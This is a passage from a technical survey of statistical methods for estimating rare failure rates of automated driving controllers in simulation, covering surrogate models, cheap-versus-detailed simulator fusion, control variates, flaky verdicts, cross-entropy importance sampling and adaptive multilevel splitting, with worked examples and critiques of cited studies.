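Renganathan and Booth plot the estimates but don't tabulate their errors. On the Herbie function, their estimate was the closest to the reference value and varied least over ten repetitions. An earlier Gaussian process method gave values that were too high, and methods that used separate runs for learning and estimating were inaccurate however they divided the budget. A version of Renganathan and Booth's estimate that used only the weighted simulator results was too low. Reusing runs with pooled weights caused the same error in the wet-bend example and may have caused it here, but missed failure regions could also explain it.

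Their preferred estimate is the surrogate's failure probability, calculated from many quick predictions, plus the weighted average of the surrogate's errors on the actual runs. The second term should cancel the surrogate's bias, but they fitted the surrogate to those same runs. A Gaussian process of the kind they define passes exactly through its training results, so its errors there are zero even if it is badly wrong elsewhere, and the corrected estimate equals the surrogate's failure probability. Their proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased also treats the proposals as fixed in advance, although earlier results influence them.

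The good results are therefore evidence that the surrogate was accurate on these six problems, which are all explicit formulas with no learned controller. To make the correction work for a learned controller, a tester could stop updating the surrogate, run a final batch of new simulations, and measure the surrogate's errors on that batch.

The method also keeps some plain sampling so that it can't overlook a failure region forever. Renganathan and Booth prove that the search eventually covers the whole scenario space, but plain draws make up at most 30% of each batch, or about 150 of 500 runs. If a failure region has a probability of 1 in 1,000, those 150 draws would miss it about 86% of the time.

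### Gradual boundaries and isolated failures

Surrogates work best when a controller gets steadily closer to failing. Suppose a car stops 3 metres short of an obstacle from 50 km/h and 1 metre short from 55 km/h. These two runs are enough to suggest that it will hit the obstacle at 60 km/h. A Gaussian process predicts failures in this way because it models similar scenarios as having similar results.

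A neural network can fail without any such warning. It might miss a runway at one distance, because of how the markings fall on the camera's pixels, and find it again slightly closer or further away. All the surrounding runs would pass, so the surrogate would predict a pass with little uncertainty, and the selection rules would give that distance low priority. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that abrupt changes can slow their method.

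Moss and colleagues chose a Gaussian process that allows fairly sharp changes between neighbouring scenarios, and used it to find several separate failure regions for the runway detector. A surrogate can therefore represent sharp edges and multiple failure regions, but it is likely to miss a region smaller than the gaps between runs.

Even a small failure region can matter if it lies in common conditions. On a normal 3-degree approach close to the runway, a failure region 0.04 degrees wide and 0.04 nautical miles (74 metres) long would have a probability of about 0.1%, a sixth of the reported failure rate. If the 999 runs were evenly spread, they would be about 0.19 degrees and 0.12 nautical miles apart. The actual runs were closer together in likely conditions, but they could still have left gaps large enough to hold such a region.

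Adding inputs such as weather, time of day and roll angle makes the gaps between tested values much larger. About a thousand runs can cover every combination of 32 values per input with two inputs, but only four values per input with five. Covering 32 values of all five inputs would take about 34 million runs.

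## A cheap simulator that decides what the detailed one runs

The surrogates in the previous section had to predict how the whole controller would behave. A tester can avoid this by running the real controller in a second, simpler simulator and saving the detailed one for scenarios where the two might produce different verdicts. *SimFusion* applies this idea to driving, using a classifier to predict before each run whether the verdicts would match. If they probably would, the scenario runs only in the simpler simulator.

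The detailed simulators model the car's physics and generate readings for its sensors. The simpler ones use a basic model of motion and supply the true positions of obstacles, which makes a test 1.8 to 4 times as fast. If a learned controller uses a neural network that fails to detect pedestrians in camera images, those failures appear only in the detailed simulator, because the simpler one bypasses the network.

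### Training, threshold and search

The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. They labelled each one an agreement if both runs passed or both failed, and a disagreement otherwise. They then trained classifiers on these labels to estimate the probability that the simulators agree, using only the scenario's settings as inputs. In a test with a crossing pedestrian, for example, the settings are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off.

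A scenario runs in the cheap simulator if this probability is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. The researchers chose 0.8 with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to recognising agreements and disagreements. A higher threshold would miss fewer failures but require more runs in the detailed simulator. In the pedestrian test, the classifier uses the seven most similar training scenarios. If these are weighted equally, at least six must be agreements for the scenario to run in the cheap simulator.

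The search starts with scenarios spread over the permitted settings. It scores each one by how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement, using the result from whichever simulator ran it. It then combines the settings of high-scoring scenarios, changes some of them slightly and runs the new scenarios. It keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round. The researchers reran every failure from the cheap simulator in the detailed one and counted only those that failed there too.

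### What the search found

They tested two driving systems that also run on research vehicles. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and respond to a slower car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner that chooses among many sampled paths, had to change lanes on a busy highway. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all the agreement was on passes, since both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

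The table shows the average number of validated failures per campaign across six campaigns, with their share of all tested scenarios in brackets. The surrogate method predicts the driving system's scores and skips the detailed run when the prediction is clear enough.

| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (2%) |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 (20%) | 129 (40%) | 16 (22%) |
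| Surrogate | 164 (55%) | 88 (10%) | 37 (15%) |
| Predicted agreement | 247 (60%) | 177 (58%) | 44 (37%) |

Across the three tests, *SimFusion* found on average 2.1 times as many validated failures as detailed-only testing. It used 31% fewer detailed runs (3,085 instead of 4,500).

The classifier probably accounts for only part of the gain. Most of it seems to come from having a faster simulator, which lets the search try more scenarios. The full method found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than a version that chose the simulator at random. For FrenetiX, this implies about 36 failures per campaign with random choice, compared with 16 with the detailed simulator alone.

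Collecting the paired training runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, and the researchers divided that time among six campaigns. A tester who ran only one pedestrian campaign would need about 150 seconds per failure including training, slightly more than the about 140 seconds needed with the detailed simulator alone.

An earlier method, *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023), also aims to find as many failures as possible in a given time. It adjusts 16 simulator settings, such as shadows and lidar detail, while learning which scenarios fail. This reduced the average time to find a failure by a factor of 18. A setting counts as successful if it is fast and gives the same pass-or-fail result as the detailed simulator, even if both results are passes. When failures are rare, a setting that never shows one would therefore do well by this measure.

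### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

*SimFusion* aims to find failures and does not estimate a failure rate. The share of its tests that failed would be a misleading estimate, because for the same driving system in the same pedestrian test it ranges from 2% to 60% depending on the method. Even among the six campaigns that used the agreement classifier, the share ranges from 39% to 76%.

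The share of failures is too low for the scenarios the search generated, because some scenarios that pass in the simpler simulator would fail in the detailed one. When the researchers reran a sample of these passes in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the lane-change test. An average pedestrian campaign had 410 scenarios, of which at most 163 passed in the simpler simulator, so at the 20% rate it may have missed up to 33 failures, or 8% of its scenarios. A tester could use the rerun as an audit sample to correct the count, as with the road-test filter.

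The corrected share would still apply only to the scenarios the campaign generated. These scenarios are not drawn from a fixed distribution, so they have no known selection probabilities to weight them by. The cheap simulator's errors also influence which scenarios the search generates.

The first round is closer to a random sample because it uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each setting's range into equal slices and takes one value from each. A tester could run all these scenarios in the detailed simulator to estimate the failure rate under a uniform distribution. But a pedestrian campaign has only 20 of them, and real pedestrians don't step out at uniformly distributed distances.

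The agreement rates of 78.5% and 62.3% have a similar limitation. The researchers took the training scenarios partly from random sampling and partly from a search, to better balance passes and failures, so the rates don't show how often the simulators would agree under a target distribution.

### Estimating a rate from two simulators

To estimate a failure rate, a tester should draw all the scenarios from the target distribution, run them in the cheap simulator and run a random subset in the detailed one as well. Let C be 1 if the controller fails in the cheap simulator and 0 if it passes, and let Y be the same for the detailed simulator. The true failure rate in the detailed simulator is

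p = E[Y] = E[C] + E[Y − C]

With N scenarios in the cheap simulator and n of them in both, the paired-difference estimator is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ Cᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Cᵢ)

The first term is the failure rate in the cheap simulator, and the second estimates the error in that rate. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the cheap simulator is, because C cancels on average.

Suppose the controller fails in 2.0% of 10,000 scenarios in the cheap simulator, and 500 of them also run in the detailed one, with these results:

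| | Passes in detailed | Fails in detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in cheap | 486 | 4 |
| Fails in cheap | 9 | 1 |

The mean difference is (4 − 9)/500, or −1.0 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 1.0%. Y − C is 1 or −1 in 13 of the 500 pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 13/500 − 0.01² = 0.0259, and the standard error of its mean is √(0.0259/500), or 0.72 percentage points. The standard error of the corrected rate is almost the same, because the cheap simulator's failure rate adds little uncertainty.

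The 500 detailed runs contain five failures, so on their own they also give an estimate of 1.0%, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/500), or 0.44 percentage points. Adding 10,000 cheap runs makes the estimate less precise, about as precise as one from 190 detailed runs alone.

### When the correction helps

If the cheap pool is large enough for its own error to be negligible, the correction helps when Y − C varies less than Y. Since

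Var(Y − C) = Var(Y) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(Y, C)

this requires Cov(Y, C) > Var(C)/2. For rare failures, the condition has a simpler form. Let a be the share of scenarios that fail in both simulators, b the share that fail only in the detailed one and c the share that fail only in the cheap one. Then Var(Y − C) is close to b + c and Var(Y) is close to a + b, so the correction helps if c < a. In other words, more than half of the cheap simulator's failures must also occur in the detailed one. In the example, only one in ten does.

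If four of the 500 scenarios had failed in both simulators, one only in the detailed simulator and one only in the cheap one, and the cheap simulator's failure rate were 1.0%, the estimate would again be 1.0%. Its standard error would be about 0.29 percentage points, well below 0.44.

A tester can limit the damage from a poor cheap simulator by applying only part of the correction. This is the method of control variates:

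p̂ = Ȳ − β × (C̄ₙ − C̄_N)

Here Ȳ is the detailed failure rate in the paired runs, and C̄ₙ and C̄_N are the cheap failure rates in the paired runs and in the whole pool. If the cheap simulator shows more failures in the paired sample than in the pool, the sample was probably harder than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. With β = 0, it ignores the cheap simulator. With β = 1, it is the paired-difference estimator. The best coefficient and the resulting variance, for a very large pool, are

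β = Cov(Y, C)/Var(C)

Var(p̂) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts. In the first example, β is 0.09 and ρ² is 0.017, so the standard error stays at 0.44 points. The cheap simulator no longer does any harm, but it doesn't help either. In the second example, β is about 0.8, ρ² is 0.64 and the standard error falls to 0.28 points.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact version for a finite pool, in which ρ² is multiplied by the share of the pool that ran only in the cheap simulator, 95% in the examples. Fitting β to the same runs adds a small bias, as with the coefficient λ in the previous section.

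Cheap runs cost something too. If a detailed run costs w times as much as a cheap one, the variance with the best coefficient is Var(Y) × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N), and the total cost is wn + N cheap runs. With the best choice of n and N, the combination beats spending the same budget on detailed runs alone only if

ρ² > 4w/(1 + w)²

ρ² has to be above 0.04 if the faster simulator is 100 times as fast as the detailed one. The threshold rises to 0.64 if it is 4 times as fast, like FrenetiX's, and to 0.92 if it is 1.8 times as fast, as in the pedestrian test.

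The simulators in *SimFusion* fall far short of this. The paper gives the precision and recall of the less detailed simulator's verdicts, but appears to have swapped the figures for the two driving systems. When each set of figures is matched to the agreement rate it fits, the implied correlations are about 0.05 for Autoware Mini and −0.14 for FrenetiX, so ρ² is at most about 0.02. Two simulators can agree on most scenarios because most scenarios pass in both, even if almost none of the failures occur in both.

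The direction of the cheap simulators' error is also unclear. According to the paper's text, failures that appear only in the detailed simulator are much more common than those that appear only in the cheap one, but the precision and recall imply the opposite. The paired estimate would correct an error in either direction.

A classifier that predicts disagreement could help with estimation if its output set each scenario's probability of getting a detailed run. The tester would then divide each observed difference by this probability, as in inverse-probability weighting. In the first example, suppose the classifier marks 1,000 of the 10,000 scenarios and these contain 80% of the disagreements. The best split of 500 detailed runs is about 200 on marked scenarios and 300 on unmarked ones. This lowers the standard error of the paired-difference estimate from 0.72 to about 0.5 points, which is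 still higher than the standard error from 500 random detailed runs alone.

### Predicting rare failures without a second simulator

The cheap result C can also come from a trained classifier. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, estimate how often demand will overload part of a power grid. Their work concerns grid outages, but the formulas hold for any rare event that either happens or doesn't. They prove that as the event becomes rarer, the share of variance removed approaches

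recall × precision

as long as the precision does not shrink to zero. In the first example above, the cheap simulator has a recall of 1/5 and a precision of 1/10. The product is 0.02, close to the exact ρ² of 0.017.

In Iyanda and Arief's simulated grid, a classifier made of many decision trees removed 60% to 64% of the variance for outage probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a million. A threshold on temperature alone removed about a quarter. The training data was just as important. The classifier was trained on 10,000 simulated days skewed toward heat and high demand. When it was trained on 10,000 ordinary days instead, it removed 34% of the variance at one in a thousand, 5% at one in ten thousand and none at lower probabilities. A tester who trains a failure predictor on ordinary driving could have the same problem.

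Even the strong classifier reduces the number of runs only by a constant factor of about 2.5 to 2.8. To estimate a one-in-a-million outage probability to within 10% with 95% confidence, Iyanda and Arief would still need 150 million simulator runs, compared with 380 million without the classifier. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs much more, but a poor proposal distribution can miss failure regions. A control variate leaves the sampling distribution unchanged, so a poor classifier saves fewer runs but does not cause failures to be missed.

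Estimating the coefficient reliably also requires enough failures. Iyanda and Arief found that with only about two observed outages, the correction could increase the variance and make the confidence interval too narrow. The intervals became reliable at about twenty outages. The first example above has five failures in the detailed simulator, only one of which also occurs in the cheap simulator. Without that shared failure, the fitted coefficient would be slightly negative.

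Fitting several coefficients is harder than fitting one. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines importance sampling with several control variates and fits their coefficients by regression. It describes this regression as difficult when scenarios have many dimensions. Luo and colleagues instead train one function to predict the detailed simulator's result from the faster one's result and features of the scenario. This can raise the correlation considerably, but the paired runs used for training can't also be used in the estimate.

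*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates to search for failures. It estimates the expected result at each candidate scenario by combining a cheap system's results with a learned model's predictions for the target system. The control-variate correction can't remove the model's errors because it pairs the cheap results with those predictions instead of with runs of the target system.

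### Verdicts that change when a run is repeated

The detailed verdict on a scenario often changes from run to run, although the examples so far have treated it as fixed. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reran 220 short routes in CARLA, the detailed simulator that *SimFusion* used for Autoware Mini, with a neural driver that uses camera and lidar data. The verdict changed between reruns on 43.6% of the routes, although the scenario and driver stayed the same. Collisions with other vehicles were among the verdicts most affected.

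Earlier work attributes such changes to the game engine behind CARLA, which runs many calculations in parallel and doesn't always finish them in the same order. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios changed verdict. The MetaDrive tests also used a different driver and simpler scenarios, so the difference can't be attributed to the simulator alone. Each CARLA route contains a dangerous event, so ordinary driving would probably show fewer changes. *SimFusion* reports little instability in its preliminary tests.

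If a scenario's result varies randomly between runs, the failure-rate estimate is still unbiased as long as the tester runs each sampled scenario once and keeps the result. The estimate becomes biased when the tester reruns only the failures. Suppose 1% of scenarios always fail and another 2% fail half the time, so the true failure rate is 2%. If a failure counts only when it happens again on a second run, the estimate converges to 1% + 2% × ¼, or 1.5%. This rule estimates E[f²] instead of E[f], where f is a scenario's probability of failing on a single run.

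One unlucky run can also mislead a search for failures by making it use an ordinary scenario as the starting point for many new ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studies how unstable verdicts affect this kind of randomised testing.

Unstable verdicts also limit how much variance any control variate can remove. Suppose 2% of scenarios fail half the time and the rest never fail. A classifier that identifies exactly those 2% has 100% recall but only 50% precision, so it removes about half the variance. No classifier can do better, because the remaining variation is random. Two simulators can also disagree on a scenario by chance, even if both have the correct failure rate for it. A tester can repeat some detailed runs to find out how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

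### From simulated failures to real ones

A detailed simulator can also give the wrong test result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran one lane-keeping model on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car reached the end each time, but the test failed in two simulators and passed in the third. At least one of these results must be wrong for a real car on that road.

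*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses real failures, from false alarms, when it shows failures that would not happen in reality. Of the 235 studies it reviewed on the differences between simulation and reality, about three quarters tried to reduce those differences, mostly by making traffic scenarios or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. More realistic images are therefore weak evidence that simulated and real tests would give the same verdict.

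Comparing the same controller in both settings is more direct. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* does this for two driving systems, using a small physical vehicle with a camera and lidar and a digital copy of it. The tests ranged from pure simulation to real driving, with two mixed setups in between. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that tests on small vehicles don't establish that results carry over to full-size cars.

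In principle, the paired estimator could correct a simulated failure rate with real drives. Luo and colleagues use control variates this way, with simulation as the cheap test and real driving as the expensive one, but they estimate average performance, with measures such as the shortest time to a possible collision. They say that extreme events and known failure types need separate work. Correcting the rate of rare crashes would require enough real crashes to compare with simulated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road.

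Regulators therefore also need other evidence to judge simulators. On 5 November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the release of ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It covers a simulation's performance, development and use. Manufacturers can use it to support their evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Manufacturers with qualified simulators still have to account for the scenarios they didn't run.

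## Two estimators compared on rare traffic violations

Two methods steer simulations towards failure and still estimate the failure rate, which a search for failures usually doesn't provide. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal distribution under which failures are common, then reweights the results to the target distribution. Adaptive multilevel splitting copies the runs that come closest to failing and continues the copies with fresh randomness, without using a proposal distribution. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) compared the two methods on four traffic rules and checked their estimates against 100,000 plain simulations.

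### A lane change with an unreliable detector

In the simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s has a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead and must change lanes while two slower vehicles move into its way. Each run lasts four seconds and starts from the same positions. All the randomness comes from the car's lidar detector, a neural network that sometimes misses a vehicle or gets its position wrong. Since most simulators can't produce realistic sensor readings, Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the detector with a perception error model fitted to 65,500 records from real driving. The model predicts how likely the detector is to miss a given vehicle and how large the position error will be. A scenario is a four-second sequence of detector errors, and the model defines the target distribution.

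Both methods require a measure of how close a run came to failing. Innes and Ramamoorthy write each traffic rule as a formula that returns a score, which is positive if the car followed the rule and negative if it broke it. For the rule on following distance, the score is roughly the actual gap minus the required gap at the moment in the run when that difference was smallest. A low positive score means the car followed the rule but nearly broke it.

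### The cross-entropy method

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method in an early test of a complete driving system, which they reported in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*.

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal distribution and simulate them. The first proposal is usually the target distribution.
2. Rank the runs by score and keep the worst, typically between 1% and 20%. If a larger share fails, keep all the failures.
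3. Give each kept run its importance weight and refit the proposal to the weighted runs.
4. Repeat the first three steps for a set number of stages.
5. Stop changing the proposal, run a new batch from it, and average the weights of the failures, counting each pass as zero.

The refit in step 3 chooses the proposal that maximises

Σ wᵢ log q(xᵢ)

over the kept runs. If the scenario fully determines the result, the ideal proposal contains only failures, in the proportions in which they occur under the target distribution. Every weight then equals p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p and all the failures, but the refit looks for the closest approximation among the distributions that the tester allows.

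Suppose it rains in 10% of scenarios under the target distribution and in 40% under the current proposal. Of the 100 worst runs, 95 are in rain and 5 are dry. Each rainy run has a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and each dry run 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The weighted totals are 23.75 and 7.5, so the next proposal has rain in 76% of scenarios, instead of the 95% it would have without weights. The weights stop the proposal from shifting towards dangerous but very unlikely conditions, as long as the batch also contains dangerous runs that are more likely.

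The separate final batch avoids the bias from reusing runs, so the estimate is unbiased if the last proposal meets the support condition.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting divides one rare event into several common ones. The version that Innes and Ramamoorthy use works as follows.

1. Simulate N scenarios from the target distribution and rank them by score.
2. Discard the K safest runs. The score at the cut-off becomes the threshold for this stage.
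3. Replace each discarded run. Copy a randomly chosen survivor up to the moment when it first crossed the threshold, then simulate the rest with new random errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches the failure level.
5. Multiply the surviving shares of all the stages by the share of final runs that fail.

Multiplying the fractions of runs that pass each threshold gives the failure probability, because a run must pass every threshold before it can fail. For example, a tester who wants to know how often a car hits the vehicle ahead could score each run by the smallest gap between them and discard 90% of 1,000 runs at each stage.

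| Starting point | Runs | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the scenario | 1,000 | 100 come within 8 metres | 10% |
| Within 8 metres | 1,000 | 100 come within 3 metres | 10% |
| Within 3 metres | 1,000 | 50 collide | 5% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05%. It takes 1,000 full runs and 1,800 partial ones, since each of the two later stages keeps the 100 surviving runs and replaces the other 900 with partial runs.

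If the runs in each stage were independent, a stage with surviving share r would add (1 − r)/(rN) to the squared relative error. The three stages here would add 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.019 = 0.037, giving a relative error of 19%. Plain sampling would need about 54,000 runs for the same precision. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that if 10% of runs survive each stage, a probability of one in a million takes about six stages.

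But the runs aren't independent, because copies of a run have the same history up to the point of copying. In the extreme case, the first few moments determine the outcome, so all copies of a run end the same way. The second and third stages then add no information, and the estimate is no better than one from the 1,000 original runs, with a relative error of about 140%.

Subset simulation, an older method from structural engineering, uses the same product but creates new runs by making small random changes to the whole scenario instead of continuing a run from the middle. It rejects any change that takes the run back above the threshold. It also rejects some changes at random so that the accepted scenarios keep their target probabilities. This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Subset simulation suits simulators that can't resume from a saved moment, but every change requires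 a complete run.

Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, said they already use such techniques and that the large number of inputs in a driving scenario is a key limitation. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that when there are several separate kinds of failure, the samples can become trapped around one of them, which makes the estimate inaccurate.

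### The estimates for each rule

Innes and Ramamoorthy started the splitting method with 250 runs and discarded 25 at each stage. The cross-entropy method had ten stages of 250 runs each and used a neural network as its proposal. They also tried a fixed proposal, in which the detector misses half of all vehicles and misplaces the others at random.

| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | 250 plain runs | Fixed proposal | Cross-entropy | Splitting |
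|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't pass traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Splitting gives estimates within about 30% of the reference value for the first three rules. Both importance samplers always underestimate the failure rate, by factors of more than a thousand. A tester who relied on the cross-entropy estimate would conclude that the car practically never brakes unnecessarily, when it does so in one run out of 500.

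For the rule against holding up traffic, the cross-entropy method produced more failures as it learned, but its estimate of the failure rate fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the proposal had moved towards a small set of unlikely failures. Suppose the car breaks the rule in 0.36% of runs because the detector slightly misplaces a vehicle, and in one run in a billion because the detector loses every vehicle at once. If the learned proposal makes the detector lose every vehicle in 60% of runs, each of those failures has a weight of 10⁻⁹/0.6. The tester then sees 60% of the runs fail but estimates a failure rate of one in a billion.

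The weights in the refit should prevent this by favouring the more likely failures, but only if those failures are in the batch. Each refit uses just 25 of the 250 runs, and once the proposal has moved away from the ordinary failures, later batches may contain none of them. For the rarest rule, the method never found a failure because the scores of its worst runs stopped improving after about the sixth stage.

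The researchers had designed this cross-entropy sampler themselves and first tested it in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022), on a car that used a camera-based detector and had to brake for the vehicle ahead. In 10,000 plain runs the car never crashed. With the learned proposal it crashed in 52 of 100 runs, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A fixed proposal led to 77 crashes in 100 runs and an estimate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. They had no reference value, so they judged the proposals by how often the car crashed and how likely those crashes were under the target distribution. The later comparison shows that a proposal can produce many failures and still give a badly wrong rate, so the 2022 estimate is hard to trust.

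### How accurate splitting was

The reference value for the rarest rule comes from only about five violations in 100,000 runs, which puts the true rate between roughly 2 and 12 in 100,000. Splitting's estimate of 35 in 100,000 (3.5 × 10⁻⁴) is well above that range. The table in the 2024 paper lists a spread of ±1.8 × 10⁻³ for this estimate over five repetitions. Five non-negative numbers with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.8 × 10⁻³, so either the spread or the number of repetitions is probably wrong. Either way, the result shows only that such violations are rare.

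The zeros for plain sampling also need some caution. The five repetitions total 1,250 plain runs, which should have included four or five cases of holding up traffic. The chance of seeing none is about 1%, so either the zeros are due to an unlikely chance or the sample was smaller than stated.

The methods also used different numbers of runs. If splitting discards a tenth of its runs at each stage, it takes about 59 stages to reach a probability of 0.2%, because 0.9⁵⁹ is 0.002. For the braking rule, that means about 1,475 partial runs in addition to the first 250. If the published spreads are standard deviations, splitting's relative error for this rule was about 105%. Plain sampling would then need about 450 runs to reach the same error, so splitting saved simulation time only if the average partial run was less than about a seventh as long as a full run. For the safe-distance rule, the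 estimates from 250 plain runs varied less than those from splitting. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the changing number of runs complicates the comparison, and they plan to compare the methods at equal computing effort.

With independent runs, the relative error for the braking rule would have been only about 16%. The copies share their earlier history, which probably explains much of the difference.

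Splitting was also sensitive to the discard rate, K. Innes and Ramamoorthy tried values from 2 to 225. For the rarest rule, values that were too low or too high often led to an extinction, a stage in which all the runs have the same score, so the method can't identify safer runs to discard or runs closer to a violation to copy.

Ties are common because the score records the worst moment of a run. If a run comes as close as 3 metres to another vehicle just before the branching point and none of its copies gets closer afterwards, every copy scores exactly 3 metres. Discarding 225 runs leaves only 25 to copy, so most runs soon descend from a few originals. Discarding two at a time would take more than a thousand stages to reach the rarest rule's failure rate, and ties can build up over those stages. A tester has to count an extinct campaign as an estimate of zero. Dropping it and starting again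 would bias the average upwards, because only campaigns that reached a failure would remain.

### A score that worsens before the failure

Like the surrogates described earlier, splitting works best when a controller gets gradually closer to failing. In the 2022 braking test, each image in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead delays the brakes a little more. Runs with five missed images end closer to a crash than runs with none, so splitting could copy them to find runs with ten missed images, then fifteen.

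With a perception network, there may be no such steps. Suppose the network recognises every vehicle except one type of trailer, which appears in one scenario out of 10,000. The car stops with at least 5 metres to spare when the network recognises the vehicle ahead, and crashes when it doesn't. No run ends with a gap between 0 and 5 metres, so the score gives no warning of the crash.

With 1,000 initial runs, splitting would probably start without a single trailer. It would copy the runs with the smallest gaps, which are small for other reasons, such as a late lane change. If the scenario fixes the type of vehicle at the start, no copy can turn into a trailer scenario. The campaign would end in an extinction or keep refining runs that can't fail. The cross-entropy method has the same weakness, because it also learns from the worst scores. (A later section explains in general why sampling misses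 such regions.)

A better score can sometimes help. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) suggests including the perception system's own errors in the score when the aim is to test perception. The score would then have intermediate steps if the network becomes less certain before it loses track of a vehicle, but not if the network is confidently wrong.

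The score can also change what counts as a failure. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time to collision, measured from the centre of the car to the edge of the other vehicle. Since a car is longer than it is wide, a sideswipe gives a lower value than a frontal crash, so many of the runs ranked most dangerous were sideswipes. The choice of score matters less if the candidates all define failure the same way. When Innes and Ramamoorthy tried three scores in the 2022 braking test, the final estimates were between 2.0 and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, although the proposals differed at intermediate stages.

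### Testing complete driving systems

The 2018 study by O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned controllers among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California. One controller drove by lidar, and the other steered by camera images. The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of plain runs, mainly by boxing the car in and making the vehicles behind it about 20% faster.

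The gain in precision was smaller. These are the estimates for the lidar controller, in events per million runs, with their standard errors.

| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
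| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

For the rarer events in the first two rows, the cross-entropy method's variance is 2.5 and 4.4 times lower than that of a plain sample of the same size. The last row shows no gain. This comparison excludes the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal (100 stages of 5,000). A plain sample of the full 600,000 runs would have been more precise in every row. Learning the proposal is therefore worthwhile only if the tester reuses it or estimates much rarer events.

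For the camera controller, learning took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs for each method, the cross-entropy estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. The largest difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance could explain the differences, but a proposal that misses some types of failure would also make the estimates too low.

A year later, Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. They changed methods because importance weights become unstable when a scenario has hundreds of inputs, and theirs had 426. They first used splitting to find failures, generating new runs as subset simulation does. Then they trained a generative model on those failures and used it as the proposal for importance sampling.

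A failure here means a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, which includes some extremely close calls. OpenPilot failed in about one simulation out of 10,000, or once in 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds. A plain sample of about 160,000 runs served as a check, but at that rate it would contain only about 16 failures. Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten for the rarest events, but plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in a thousand. Adding the generative model reduced the variance by a factor of about a hundred, even counting the runs spent on splitting.

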